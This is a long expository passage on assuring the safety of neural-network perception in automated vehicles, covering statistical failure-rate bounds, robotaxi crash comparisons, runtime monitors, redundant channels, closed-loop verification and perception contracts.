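Until then, an assessor can run two verifiers and compare their answers. The verifiers should not share code. SuperSimple, for example, uses a library written by the α,β-CROWN team, so a bug in that library could cause the same error in both programs. Proof records would also make it much less important who wrote the verifier. An assessor could accept a proof from Vibecheck without reading its AI-written code, provided the checker is correct and describes the same network that runs in the car.

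## Estimating failure rates from driving and test data

SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. Engineers can check such a rate by running the network on sample images and counting its errors. For a whole car, they can count accidents per kilometre. Neither method requires access to the network's weights, but the worst failures are rare, and showing that they are rare takes a great deal of testing.

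### The bound of three divided by n

Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p and that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who has seen n successes can rule out every p that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

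p ≈ 3/n

If a system is tested on n independent images without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For example, 3,000 independent images without a false detection give a bound of one per thousand, which is SMIRK's limit for false detections. The true rate may be much lower.

Some statisticians prefer to start with a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do this for a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

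t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent. With the same starting belief, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 3/t₀ is 5 per cent, so the two approaches agree. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who wants to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand must have believed in roughly that figure before the test began.

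### Two billion kilometres or 6.62 billion

German motorways have one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres on average, a figure that Wachenfeld and Winner, in *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens*, take from official statistics for their chapter on releasing autonomous vehicles for production. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car is no worse, engineers would have to drive it

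3 × 662 million ≈ 2 billion km

without a fatal accident. A hundred cars travelling at 100 km/h day and night would take almost 23 years.

A larger figure, 6.62 billion kilometres, also circulates. Ghalan and colleagues give it as the distance needed to demonstrate an improvement over human drivers on such a road, and credit it to Wachenfeld and Winner, whose chapter is the original source. It is larger because it allows for accidents during the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three fatal accidents in 2 billion kilometres and would have only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Even a car twice as safe would pass only 22 per cent of the time. A longer test can tolerate a few accidents, which gives a good car a fairer chance. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur, gives these distances for the motorway:

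| Fatal accidents allowed | Distance needed | How much safer the car must be for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 billion km | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 3.1 billion km | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.2 billion km | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 7.0 billion km | 1.9 times |

Wachenfeld and Winner get their figure of 6.62 billion by rounding the last row to ten times the average distance between accidents. The figure applies to a car that is already about twice as safe as human drivers, and that car would still fail the test nearly half the time. Ghalan and colleagues leave out both the assumed level of safety and the chance of failing.

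A smaller improvement takes much more driving to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + z) / (λ₀ − λ))²

where n is the distance, λ₀ the human fatality rate and λ the car's. The number 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and z depends on the desired chance of passing. In the United States, λ₀ was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For a car that is 20 per cent safer, an even chance (z = 0) takes 5 billion miles and an 80 per cent chance (z = 0.842) takes 11 billion. If the car is only 5 per cent safer, an 80 per cent chance takes 215 billion miles. Merely ruling out a rate above the human one takes 275 million miles without a death, by the same rule as before.

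Carmakers drive far less than this before they sell a driver-assistance system, up to 2 million kilometres according to Wachenfeld and Winner. During such tests of an emergency brake, the milder first stage intervened once every 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres and the stronger second stage never did. By the 3/n bound, the second stage could still intervene up to 1.5 times per million kilometres. For a million cars that each cover 15,000 kilometres a year, that would be up to 22,500 interventions a year, and the test could not show how many of them would be false alarms. Carmakers have accepted this uncertainty because a driver is there to correct the system, although this safeguard works less well against ghost braking.

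### Earlier warnings from aviation

Engineers met this limit in aircraft software long before companies tried to sell self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

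Fixing faults during the test does not shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli of NASA fitted a trend to the failure rates of a small experimental program as its bugs were removed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less.

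Proving that a car is safe takes less evidence than proving that an aircraft is. One fatal accident per 662 million kilometres is one per 6.6 million hours at 100 km/h. That rate is about 150 times higher than the limit Littlewood and Strigini quote for airliners, which is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Large fleets of cars can also accumulate hours quickly once they are on sale. Safety is therefore hard to prove mainly before release.

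Simulation can supply more test hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper and find its basic message still valid, though cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that with so many tests, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and the method for judging whether each output was correct. A billion simulated images would give a very precise estimate of SMIRK's failure rate in the simulator but would barely reduce the uncertainty about its failure rate on real roads.

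### From hours to camera images

A camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a network errs with probability p on each image, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(108,000t)

Butler and Finelli use this conversion for any program that processes inputs at a fixed rate. At 108,000 images per hour, an error rate of one per million images produces an error about every nine hours. Counting images instead of hours doesn't shorten the test, because each hour provides 108,000 chances to fail but the permitted error rate per image is 108,000 times smaller than the permitted rate per hour.

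However, neighbouring images are not independent. Suppose the car encounters a new situation every ten seconds. An hour then contains 360 situations, each with 300 images of much the same street and people. If the network makes no errors in that hour, treating the images as independent gives an upper bound of one error per 36,000 images. But if the network gets either all or none of a situation's images right, the bound is 3/360, or one failure per 120 situations, which is a failure rate 300 times higher.

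Dependence between images also matters when engineers estimate how often a detector misses someone in several images in a row. With SMIRK's permitted miss rate of 7 per cent, five independent misses in a row would have a probability of 0.07⁵, about one in 600,000. But if the network misses a person because their dark coat blends into a dark hedge, it will probably miss them in the next image too. In the worst case, the probability of five misses stays at 7 per cent, about 40,000 times higher. Borg and colleagues' separate target for five-image sequences avoids this mistake because engineers can test it by counting sequences directly. To support its limit of 1 per cent, 300 sequences from independent scenarios are enough, provided none of them breaks the rule.

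Estimating a failure rate also requires a correct label for every image. The car's own records do not show that it missed a pedestrian, so people or a better sensor must label the scene. If one image in a thousand is labeled wrongly, an assessor cannot use the labels to confirm an error rate of one per million.

### Changed software, changed roads, unrepresentative tests

The 3/n bound assumes that p stays constant, but a software update can easily change it. Most statistical models of debugging treat every fix as successful, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Even a small update to a neural network can change its behaviour a lot, because a retrained network may treat unfamiliar inputs differently,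 as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did. An assessor who wants to count kilometres driven with the old network needs a separate argument that the new one is at least as good.

A new environment changes p as well. Littlewood and Strigini write that nobody can use a program's test results in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knows how to measure how demanding an environment is. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry, but they have no equivalent test for a detector, since a street that is difficult for people may be easy for the network and vice versa.

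Even in the right environment, the test images may contain the wrong mixture. Imagine a detector that misses 4 per cent of adults and 20 per cent of children. If 2 per cent of the pedestrians in the test are children, it misses

0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 20 = 4.3 per cent

and meets SMIRK's limit of 7 per cent. Outside a school where half the pedestrians are children, it misses 12 per cent. An assessor who has measured both groups can recalculate the average for any street, but only if the labels record who is a child and the test contains enough children to measure their rate. The operational design domain does not settle this by itself. It lists permitted conditions, whereas the calculation needs to know how often each occurs.

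### Brighter images and missed objects

Splitting test results by condition can also lead engineers to the wrong remedy. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, illustrate this with a camera-based detector and invented data. Weather affects both how bright an object appears and how often the detector misses it. In their example it is sunny 60 per cent of the time, rainy 30 per cent and snowy 10 per cent. Their probabilities give these miss rates:

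| Brightness | Miss rate in images that have this brightness | Miss rate if every image had this brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| Medium | 5.3 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| High | 4.8 per cent | 5.9 per cent |

The detector misses 5.5 per cent of objects overall. Going by the middle column, an engineer would brighten the images, because the detector does best on bright ones. But 82.5 per cent of the bright images were taken in sunshine, where detection is easy at any brightness. The last column keeps the weather as it is and changes only the brightness:

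miss rate if bright = 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 5.85 per cent

The three percentages are the miss rates for bright objects in sun, rain and snow. High brightness therefore slightly increases the miss rate. When Gansch and colleagues model a step that brightens the images, the miss rate rises from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. A step that moves the images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

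Weather is a confounder here because it affects both the brightness and the misses. The overall rate of 5.5 per cent is still a correct estimate as long as the weather, the camera and the software stay the same. The error arises when somebody uses the statistics to predict the effect of a change. Gansch and colleagues avoid this error by having experts draw a diagram of causes and then estimating the probabilities from data. This works if the diagram is right and the test records include the weather. If nobody recorded the weather, more images of the same kind would make the misleading comparison more precise without correcting it.

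### Robotaxis and human drivers

The best evidence that cars with learned perception can drive safely comes from robotaxis. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by July 2026. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, they had 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 93 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians, 84 per cent fewer crashes with cyclists and 96 per cent fewer crashes at junctions. These are Waymo's own figures, but Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who argues for faster adoption, says that analyses in peer-reviewed journals reached similar conclusions.

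Such a comparison divides the robotaxis' crashes per mile by the human crashes per mile in the same area. Its precision depends on the number of crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 6, a reduction of 94 per cent. If the human figure is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the robotaxis is about 2 to 13 crashes, or a reduction of 87 to 98 per cent. With one robotaxi crash where humans would have had 17, the reduction is still 94 per cent, but the interval runs from 67 to almost 100 per cent.

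The mileage is large enough to compare injuries but not deaths. At the American average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 170 over this distance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 161 million miles are enough for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement in injuries. At the average rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only 2.4 deaths. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the upper bound on Waymo's fatality rate would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

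A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI objected to earlier comparisons with human drivers because robotaxis drove new, expensive cars at fairly low speeds, avoided rural roads and saw little bad weather. People would also crash less in those conditions. Limiting the comparison to the same roads removes some of these differences, though not the age of the cars. The remaining differences would have to make human drivers about 17 times safer to cancel a 94 per cent reduction. They could considerably change the size of Waymo's advantage, but are unlikely to reverse it.

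The human crash rate is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The fatality rate for human drivers also changes over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In *Approach for a Reliability Proof of Autonomous Vehicles Compared to Human Drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) say the main obstacle to a fair comparison is the lack of data on people driving in similar conditions. Using records from California's vehicle authority up to February 2024, they conclude that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco were at least as reliable as comparable human drivers.

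A more fundamental objection is that crash statistics cannot justify the tests. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who believes that a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because doctors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group. Here the control group is human drivers, and Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than they do. The objection is stronger for a new system with no record, because its first miles expose other road users to an unknown risk.

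### What crash rates leave open about the network

Like the mileage, these crash rates are evidence about a whole system in the places where it operated, not about its camera network alone. They are also averages over past driving, during which Waymo probably changed its software many times. A camera network that misses one pedestrian in a hundred could be part of a very safe car if a lidar detects nearly all the people the camera misses. The same network could be dangerous in a car that relies only on a camera, as SMIRK does for its final check for pedestrians. To evaluate the network, an assessor needs records of what it reported and what was actually there.

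Miles driven by identical cars are not fully independent either. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to a third of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treated the dark lights as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped in clusters and blocked junctions. Slotkin reports that nobody was hurt and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but one unusual event still affected much of the fleet at once. A million uneventful miles in another city that evening would have given almost no evidence about how the cars handle a power cut.

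### A statistical certificate for emergency braking

Levy and Perl propose making failure rates part of regulation. An authority would publish an acceptable failure probability δ and describe the changes to the input that the system must withstand. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the failure probability is no higher than δ. This separates the political decision about how many failures people will accept from a measurement that others can repeat.

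Their example is a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, with δ set at one in a billion per hour, as in aviation. They divide this allowance between glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. For each condition, the developer takes images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian and alters them at random. RoMA estimates each image's probability of error from these samples. The developer averages the estimates and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one:

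margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here n is the number of images and α the accepted probability that the margin is too small. Levy and Perl choose α = 0.01 and say that developers can work out n in advance. A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images than necessary for such rare events, as Levy and Perl partly acknowledge when they call it conservative. Counting errors instead would require 4.6 billion independent altered images with no errors, by the 99 per cent version of the 3/n bound.

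Even that would not be enough, because the example compares a limit per hour with a probability per image. At SMIRK's rate of ten images a second, one failure per billion hours corresponds to one per 36 trillion images if the errors are independent.

RoMA could reduce the sampling, because assuming that scores are normally distributed makes it possible to calculate the probability of extreme values. But a one-in-a-billion score lies six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. The test that Levy and Perl recommend for checking the distribution can therefore detect a poor fit near the average but not that far from it. RoMA's reported accuracy is within 1 per cent, but if this means one percentage point, the error could be ten million times larger than δ.

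The choice of images is a more basic problem. The procedure starts only from pedestrians the network has already detected, so it excludes those the network misses in unaltered images. A detector that missed 7 per cent of pedestrians could receive the certificate if its correct answers were stable enough. An assessor would need a separate test on a representative sample of all pedestrians.

Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and have not yet applied it to a real braking system. They say the certificate does not cover unfamiliar inputs, so they rely on a monitor in the car to detect when conditions have left the certified range and start a safe manoeuvre.

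## Building a safe system around an unverified network

The certificate that Levy and Perl propose relies on a monitor that detects when the car has left the certified conditions. A monitor is one of several ways to use a network that nobody can verify. Engineers can also add a second network or sensor, let a simple conventional program control the brakes, or prove that the car is safe as long as the network's errors stay within a bound. The assessor then has to show, for example, that two networks rarely fail together, rather than that one network is always right.

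### Scores for unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor computes a score for each image and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Many monitors use the values in the network's inner layers to measure how far an image is from the training data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tests several such scores. One is the distance from the new image to the fifth-nearest training image. Suppose a monitor uses only two inner values, and the nearest training images all lie close to (0.2, 0.9). A new image at (0.3, 0.8) is about 0.14 away and counts as familiar, while one at (0.9, 0.1) is about 1.06 away. Another score depends on how strongly the inner values vary together, and flags images outside the range found in training.

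Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the alarm goes off for 5 per cent of the held-back images that the detector handles correctly. At ten images a second, as in SMIRK, that would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. Reducing this to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of one in 36,000, and a threshold set for that rate would let many more unfamiliar images pass. Valentin warns that simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

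A network can also be right about an unfamiliar image. Valentin asks whether a new combination of known features should count as unfamiliar even if the model handles it well. For example, a detector trained on adults by day, adults at night and children by day might detect children at night correctly, which would make an alarm unnecessary.

The reverse case, in which a detector misses people in familiar images, is more dangerous. Zimmermann and colleagues tested YOLOv8l, a large detector, on everyday photographs from the same collection as its training data, and it found 64.3 per cent of the people. Filtering out suspicious images with three unfamiliarity scores raised the share found in the remaining images only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent.

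### Predicting missed objects

Engineers can instead train a monitor to predict the detector's mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs on photographs in which the detector, YOLOv8l, had missed somebody and others in which it had found everyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. The detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. This is a large gain, but the figure excludes everyone in the rejected photographs, and a car would need some other way to protect them.

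Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for driving data that checks CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in lidar scans. The monitor computes five statistics, such as the average and the maximum, for each channel of the detector's inner layers, and a small network then looks for signs of error in four successive scans. A scan counts as an error if the detector missed a road user up to 50 metres ahead and no more than 5.5 metres to either side. This happened in 918 of the 6,019 test scans, or about 15 per cent.

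The monitor's threshold determines how many of these errors it catches and how many good scans it flags by mistake. The last column follows from the other two and the number of errors:

| Errors caught | Good scans flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 23.9 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 50.2 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 64.2 per cent | 20 per cent |
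| 95 per cent | 75.9 per cent | 18 per cent |

At the strictest setting in the table, the monitor raises an alarm on almost four scans in five. An alarm increases the probability of a missed object only from 15 to 18 per cent. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability to under 4 per cent. A car could not brake on every alarm, but it might use the alarms to decide when to drive more slowly. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

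Yatbaz and colleagues measure performance as the probability that a scan with an error gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and their monitor reaches 0.704. A version that looked at one scan at a time scored 0.686, so following the scene over time helped a little. Using the detector's own confidence as the warning signal gave 0.436, which is worse than guessing. They suspect this is because scans with errors tend to contain more objects, at least one of which the detector finds with high confidence. If so, a monitor that had only learned to recognise busy scenes would also beat guessing, and the published scores do not rule this out.

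### Who monitors the monitor

A learned monitor is open to the same doubt as the detector, because its training examples don't establish how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to make their monitor fail safely. The monitor turns the detector's values and DINO's values into two lists of 64 numbers and accepts an image only if the lists point in nearly the same direction, which two random lists of that length almost never do. They argue that if an unfamiliar image disrupts either network, the lists should diverge and trigger an alarm.

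Their results show that this often does not happen. They tested the monitor on six kinds of unfamiliar image, using the threshold they had set on ordinary photographs. In the cartoons that the monitor accepted, the detector found only 19.3 per cent of the people, and the average over all six kinds was 34.2 per cent. Unfamiliar images evidently do not produce random lists. Cars rarely encounter cartoons, and the detector did much better in accepted images with rain, snow or fog, but even there it found only 71.4 per cent of the people.

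A monitor's effect also depends on what the car does after an alarm. SMIRK's anomaly detector checks an image only after the network has reported a pedestrian, and an alarm cancels the braking. The detector can prevent ghost braking, but it cannot trigger braking for a pedestrian the network missed. It may also cancel braking for a pedestrian the network correctly found, if that person looks unlike the training data.

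Some useful checks don't need machine learning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that monitoring has to cover the sensors, the flow of data and delays in the model, as well as detect unfamiliar data. An assessor can read the few lines of ordinary code needed to check whether the camera has delivered a new image in the last tenth of a second.

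### Two channels and their shared errors

Engineers have long protected systems against failure by duplicating parts. Suppose that two perception channels each miss a pedestrian with probability p, and that the car brakes if either channel finds one. The car then fails to brake only if both miss. The probability of that depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together:

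P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.65 | 1 in 1,500 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which sounds small, makes joint failures about a hundred times more frequent than independence would.

Independent channels would also greatly reduce the test data needed, because each channel could have a far higher failure rate than the whole system. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that showing a perception system to be clearly safer than human drivers takes at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

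Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation for pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Changing the number of layers or the method for setting the starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

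In another test, five networks each classified about 91 per cent of the letters correctly. All five were wrong on about 4 per cent of the letters, whereas if their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on only a few in a million. The correlation between their errors was highest, close to 1, where the networks were most confident. A second network of the same kind therefore helps least when the first is confidently wrong, although some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels in the test data.

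The researchers also tried to train the networks to err differently by adding a penalty for making the same mistake. With a very strong penalty, the correlation for letters fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91 to 72 per cent. A mild penalty worked better and improved the joint accuracy of two networks by almost one percentage point.

Giving each network a different view of the object had a much larger effect. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional digits and showed each of five networks the digit from its own angle, as a stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.24. All five networks were wrong on about 3 per cent of the digits, compared with about 0.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on the road, but there are physical reasons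 to expect different sensors to help. Darkness, for example, affects a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light, though dense fog affects both.

To rely on redundancy, an assessor has to show that the correlation between the channels' failures is low, which takes a lot of data. If each channel fails once in a thousand images and the target for joint failures is about one in a million, the correlation has to be around 0.001 or less. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, confirming that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2.7 million images, even if the true correlation is zero. That is only about 10 per cent fewer than the roughly 3 million needed to test the joint failure rate directly, by the 3/n bound.

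### Driverless freight trains

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) combines redundancy with conventional control in a design for driverless freight trains on open tracks. The paper argues that an authority could certify such a train today, using newer standards for the learned parts. The design allows learning only in perception, for tasks such as detecting obstacles and reading signals. A conventional program, the kernel, decides when to brake. The kernel follows fixed rules, so engineers can specify and verify it as they do for existing trains.

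Each obstacle-detection module has two cameras with separate processors. One processor runs a neural network and the other can use conventional image recognition. The module reports an obstacle if either processor does. If a module's sensors fail, the kernel can stop the train and hand it over to a person. Three such modules run in parallel, and the train makes an emergency stop unless they all agree.

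The calculation behind the safety claim is short. Suppose that each processor misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the two in a module are independent, the module misses

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

or 0.16 per cent. Peleska and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. One module would then make about 1.3 dangerous errors in 10,000 hours, which is far too many. Three independent modules would all miss at a rate of

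2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The limit they consider acceptable for freight trains is 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 300 times higher.

This margin depends on errors being independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of the two processors in each module, the rate is still about 10⁻⁸ per hour. But with the same correlation between the errors of different modules, Gottschalk and colleagues' approximation for three channels gives about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 40 times the limit. The modules might make the same error if, for example, a fallen branch is the same colour as the track bed.

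Peleska and colleagues propose testing whether processors are independent by identifying the pixels that led each one to its result. For example, one may recognise a car on the track by its wheels and another by its radiator grille. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. This is a sensible way to find processors that work too much alike, but it is weaker evidence about joint errors, because two processors can use different parts of an image and still both fail on a dark object at dusk. To stay within the limit, all six processors may miss the same obstacle at most once in about 830,000, and a test on pixels does not measure anything that rare.

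### Why cars are harder

Trains avoid many of the difficulties that cars face. A signalling system keeps other trains off the track, so the detector only has to find things that should not be there. The train also receives permission to travel only on suitable track, whereas a driver can take a car outside its operational design domain. Peleska and colleagues limit their claim to speeds of up to 120 km/h because they know of no published failure rates for faster trains. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

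Cars also meet far more people than trains do. If a car in a city passes 100 pedestrians an hour who could step into its path, then over 24 hours of driving it has 1,200 times as many chances to fail to detect someone as a train that meets two obstacles a day.

The greatest difference is that stopping for no reason delays a train but can cause a crash in a car. At 70 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 29 metres before braking. If the car in front brakes fully for no reason and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the two cars collide unless the gap was at least 29 metres. Too many false alarms can also lead people to switch a safeguard off, so that it no longer protects against real dangers. Uber's developers switched off the erratic emergency braking of the car that crashed in Tempe.

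Requiring two channels to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms, but a miss by either channel then prevents braking. Braking when either channel reports a pedestrian reduces misses but increases false alarms. If each channel produces one false detection per thousand images, together they produce up to two. At ten images a second, that would be up to one false detection every 50 seconds if the car checked every image. SMIRK avoids most of these false detections by running its network only when the radar has found something ahead.

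A carmaker could also let the conventional radar program brake on its own. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.2 seconds at that speed. The program could leave the decision to the network until a collision with a stationary object was only slightly more than 1.2 seconds away, and then brake for anything still in the path. An assessor could read every line of this program. But radar also detects metal drain covers and low bridges, and a program that cannot distinguish them from people would brake for them too. The developers would have to make it less sensitive, and it would then miss some pedestrians.

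### Proofs about the closed loop

Neither of these designs comes with a proof that the car will not hit anyone. To prove that, a verifier has to model the car's movement as well as the network. It starts with a set of possible situations, computes bounds on the network's commands, and uses the equations of motion to bound the situations that can follow a moment later. It repeats these steps until it reaches the end of the period being checked. If none of the computed situations is dangerous, the verifier has proved that the car will not hit anyone during that period. Engineers call this closed-loop verification because each command changes the network's next input.

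Four programs took part in the 2026 competition for such proofs, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. One task is an adaptive cruise control. Its network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. The two cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart at about 110 km/h, and the one in front suddenly slows down. The verifier must prove that for the next five seconds the distance never falls below

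10 metres + 1.4 seconds × own speed

or about 52 metres at a speed of 30 metres per second. All four programs proved this, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

The method can fail on harder tasks because the bounds are slightly too wide at every step, and the excess can build up. In a spacecraft-docking task, simulated flights looked stable, but the ranges computed by the program CORA grew so fast that the proof failed. None of the other programs solved the task either. The result can also depend on details of the model. Three programs proved that a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds moves a pendulum into the required range. The fourth, immrax, treats the command as changing continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails.

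None of the networks in the competition processes images. They have at most 12 inputs and about a thousand neurons, and they receive distances and speeds as numbers. The cruise-control proof therefore assumes that the controller receives the exact distance to the vehicle ahead, although on the road that number comes from perception.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and colleagues address this gap with a perception contract, which states how large the perception error may be (Quanta Magazine, *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*). They prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within that range. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

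For emergency braking, a simple contract could say that in every image, the network reports a pedestrian ahead with a distance error of at most 0.5 metres. Take a car at 70 km/h that needs 23.6 metres to stop, and a pedestrian who stands still. The car moves 1.9 metres between two images. The rule is to brake as soon as the reported distance is at most

23.6 + 0.5 + 1.9 = 26.0 metres

In the first image where the true distance is 25.5 metres or less, the reported distance is at most 26.0 metres, so the car brakes. In the previous image, the pedestrian was more than 25.5 metres away, and the car has since moved 1.9 metres, so at least 23.6 metres remain, which is enough. If the contract allows the network to miss single images but never two in a row, the car has to start braking another 1.9 metres earlier.

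The proof uses only the reported distance, so it does not need to describe a pedestrian in pixels. It also shows which errors matter. A distance error of 0.4 metres and any error about someone 80 metres away are both harmless here. Luca Carlone of MIT told Quanta Magazine that perception only has to be "good enough so as not to put safety at risk".

However, somebody still has to guarantee that the network meets the contract. Mitra's team offers a statistical guarantee of the degree to which a given network meets the bounds. If the network goes through 3,000 independent encounters with pedestrians without a breach, the 3/n bound shows that it breaches the contract in at most one encounter in a thousand, as long as future encounters resemble the tested ones. The proof then covers the other 999 but doesn't apply to the breach. The worst kind of breach is when the network never reports a pedestrian.

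The method works best where the scene is simple and engineers can measure the error well. Mitra's team has used it for keeping a car in its lane and for landing aircraft. According to Quanta Magazine, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Dragos Margineantu, chief AI technologist at Boeing, said that determining the uncertainty in the estimates is one of the biggest challenges. For a pedestrian detector, that uncertainty includes people unlike any in the test data. The contract therefore does not remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it defines much more precisely what engineers have to show by testing.

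### Networks with a list of exceptions

For some networks, engineers can correct every error in advance instead of relying on statistics. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for simplified versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues verified. A large table lists the right advice for each situation, but even the reduced two-gigabyte version is too big for a current flight computer, which may have only half a gigabyte of memory.

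The engineers train a network to imitate the table, run it on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong. In flight, the system first checks this list of exceptions, called a safety net, and runs the network only if the list has no matching entry. If the table has a million entries and the network gets 97 per cent right, the list contains 30,000. Christensen and colleagues' networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy with three to five hidden layers. Together with its list, the network for horizontal manoeuvres took up almost a thousand times less space than the table, and the one for vertical manoeuvres more than ten times less.

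The combined system agrees with the table at every point the table contains, however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer. The system therefore also repeats any errors in the table. For situations between those points, an earlier version of the method divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network throughout each box.

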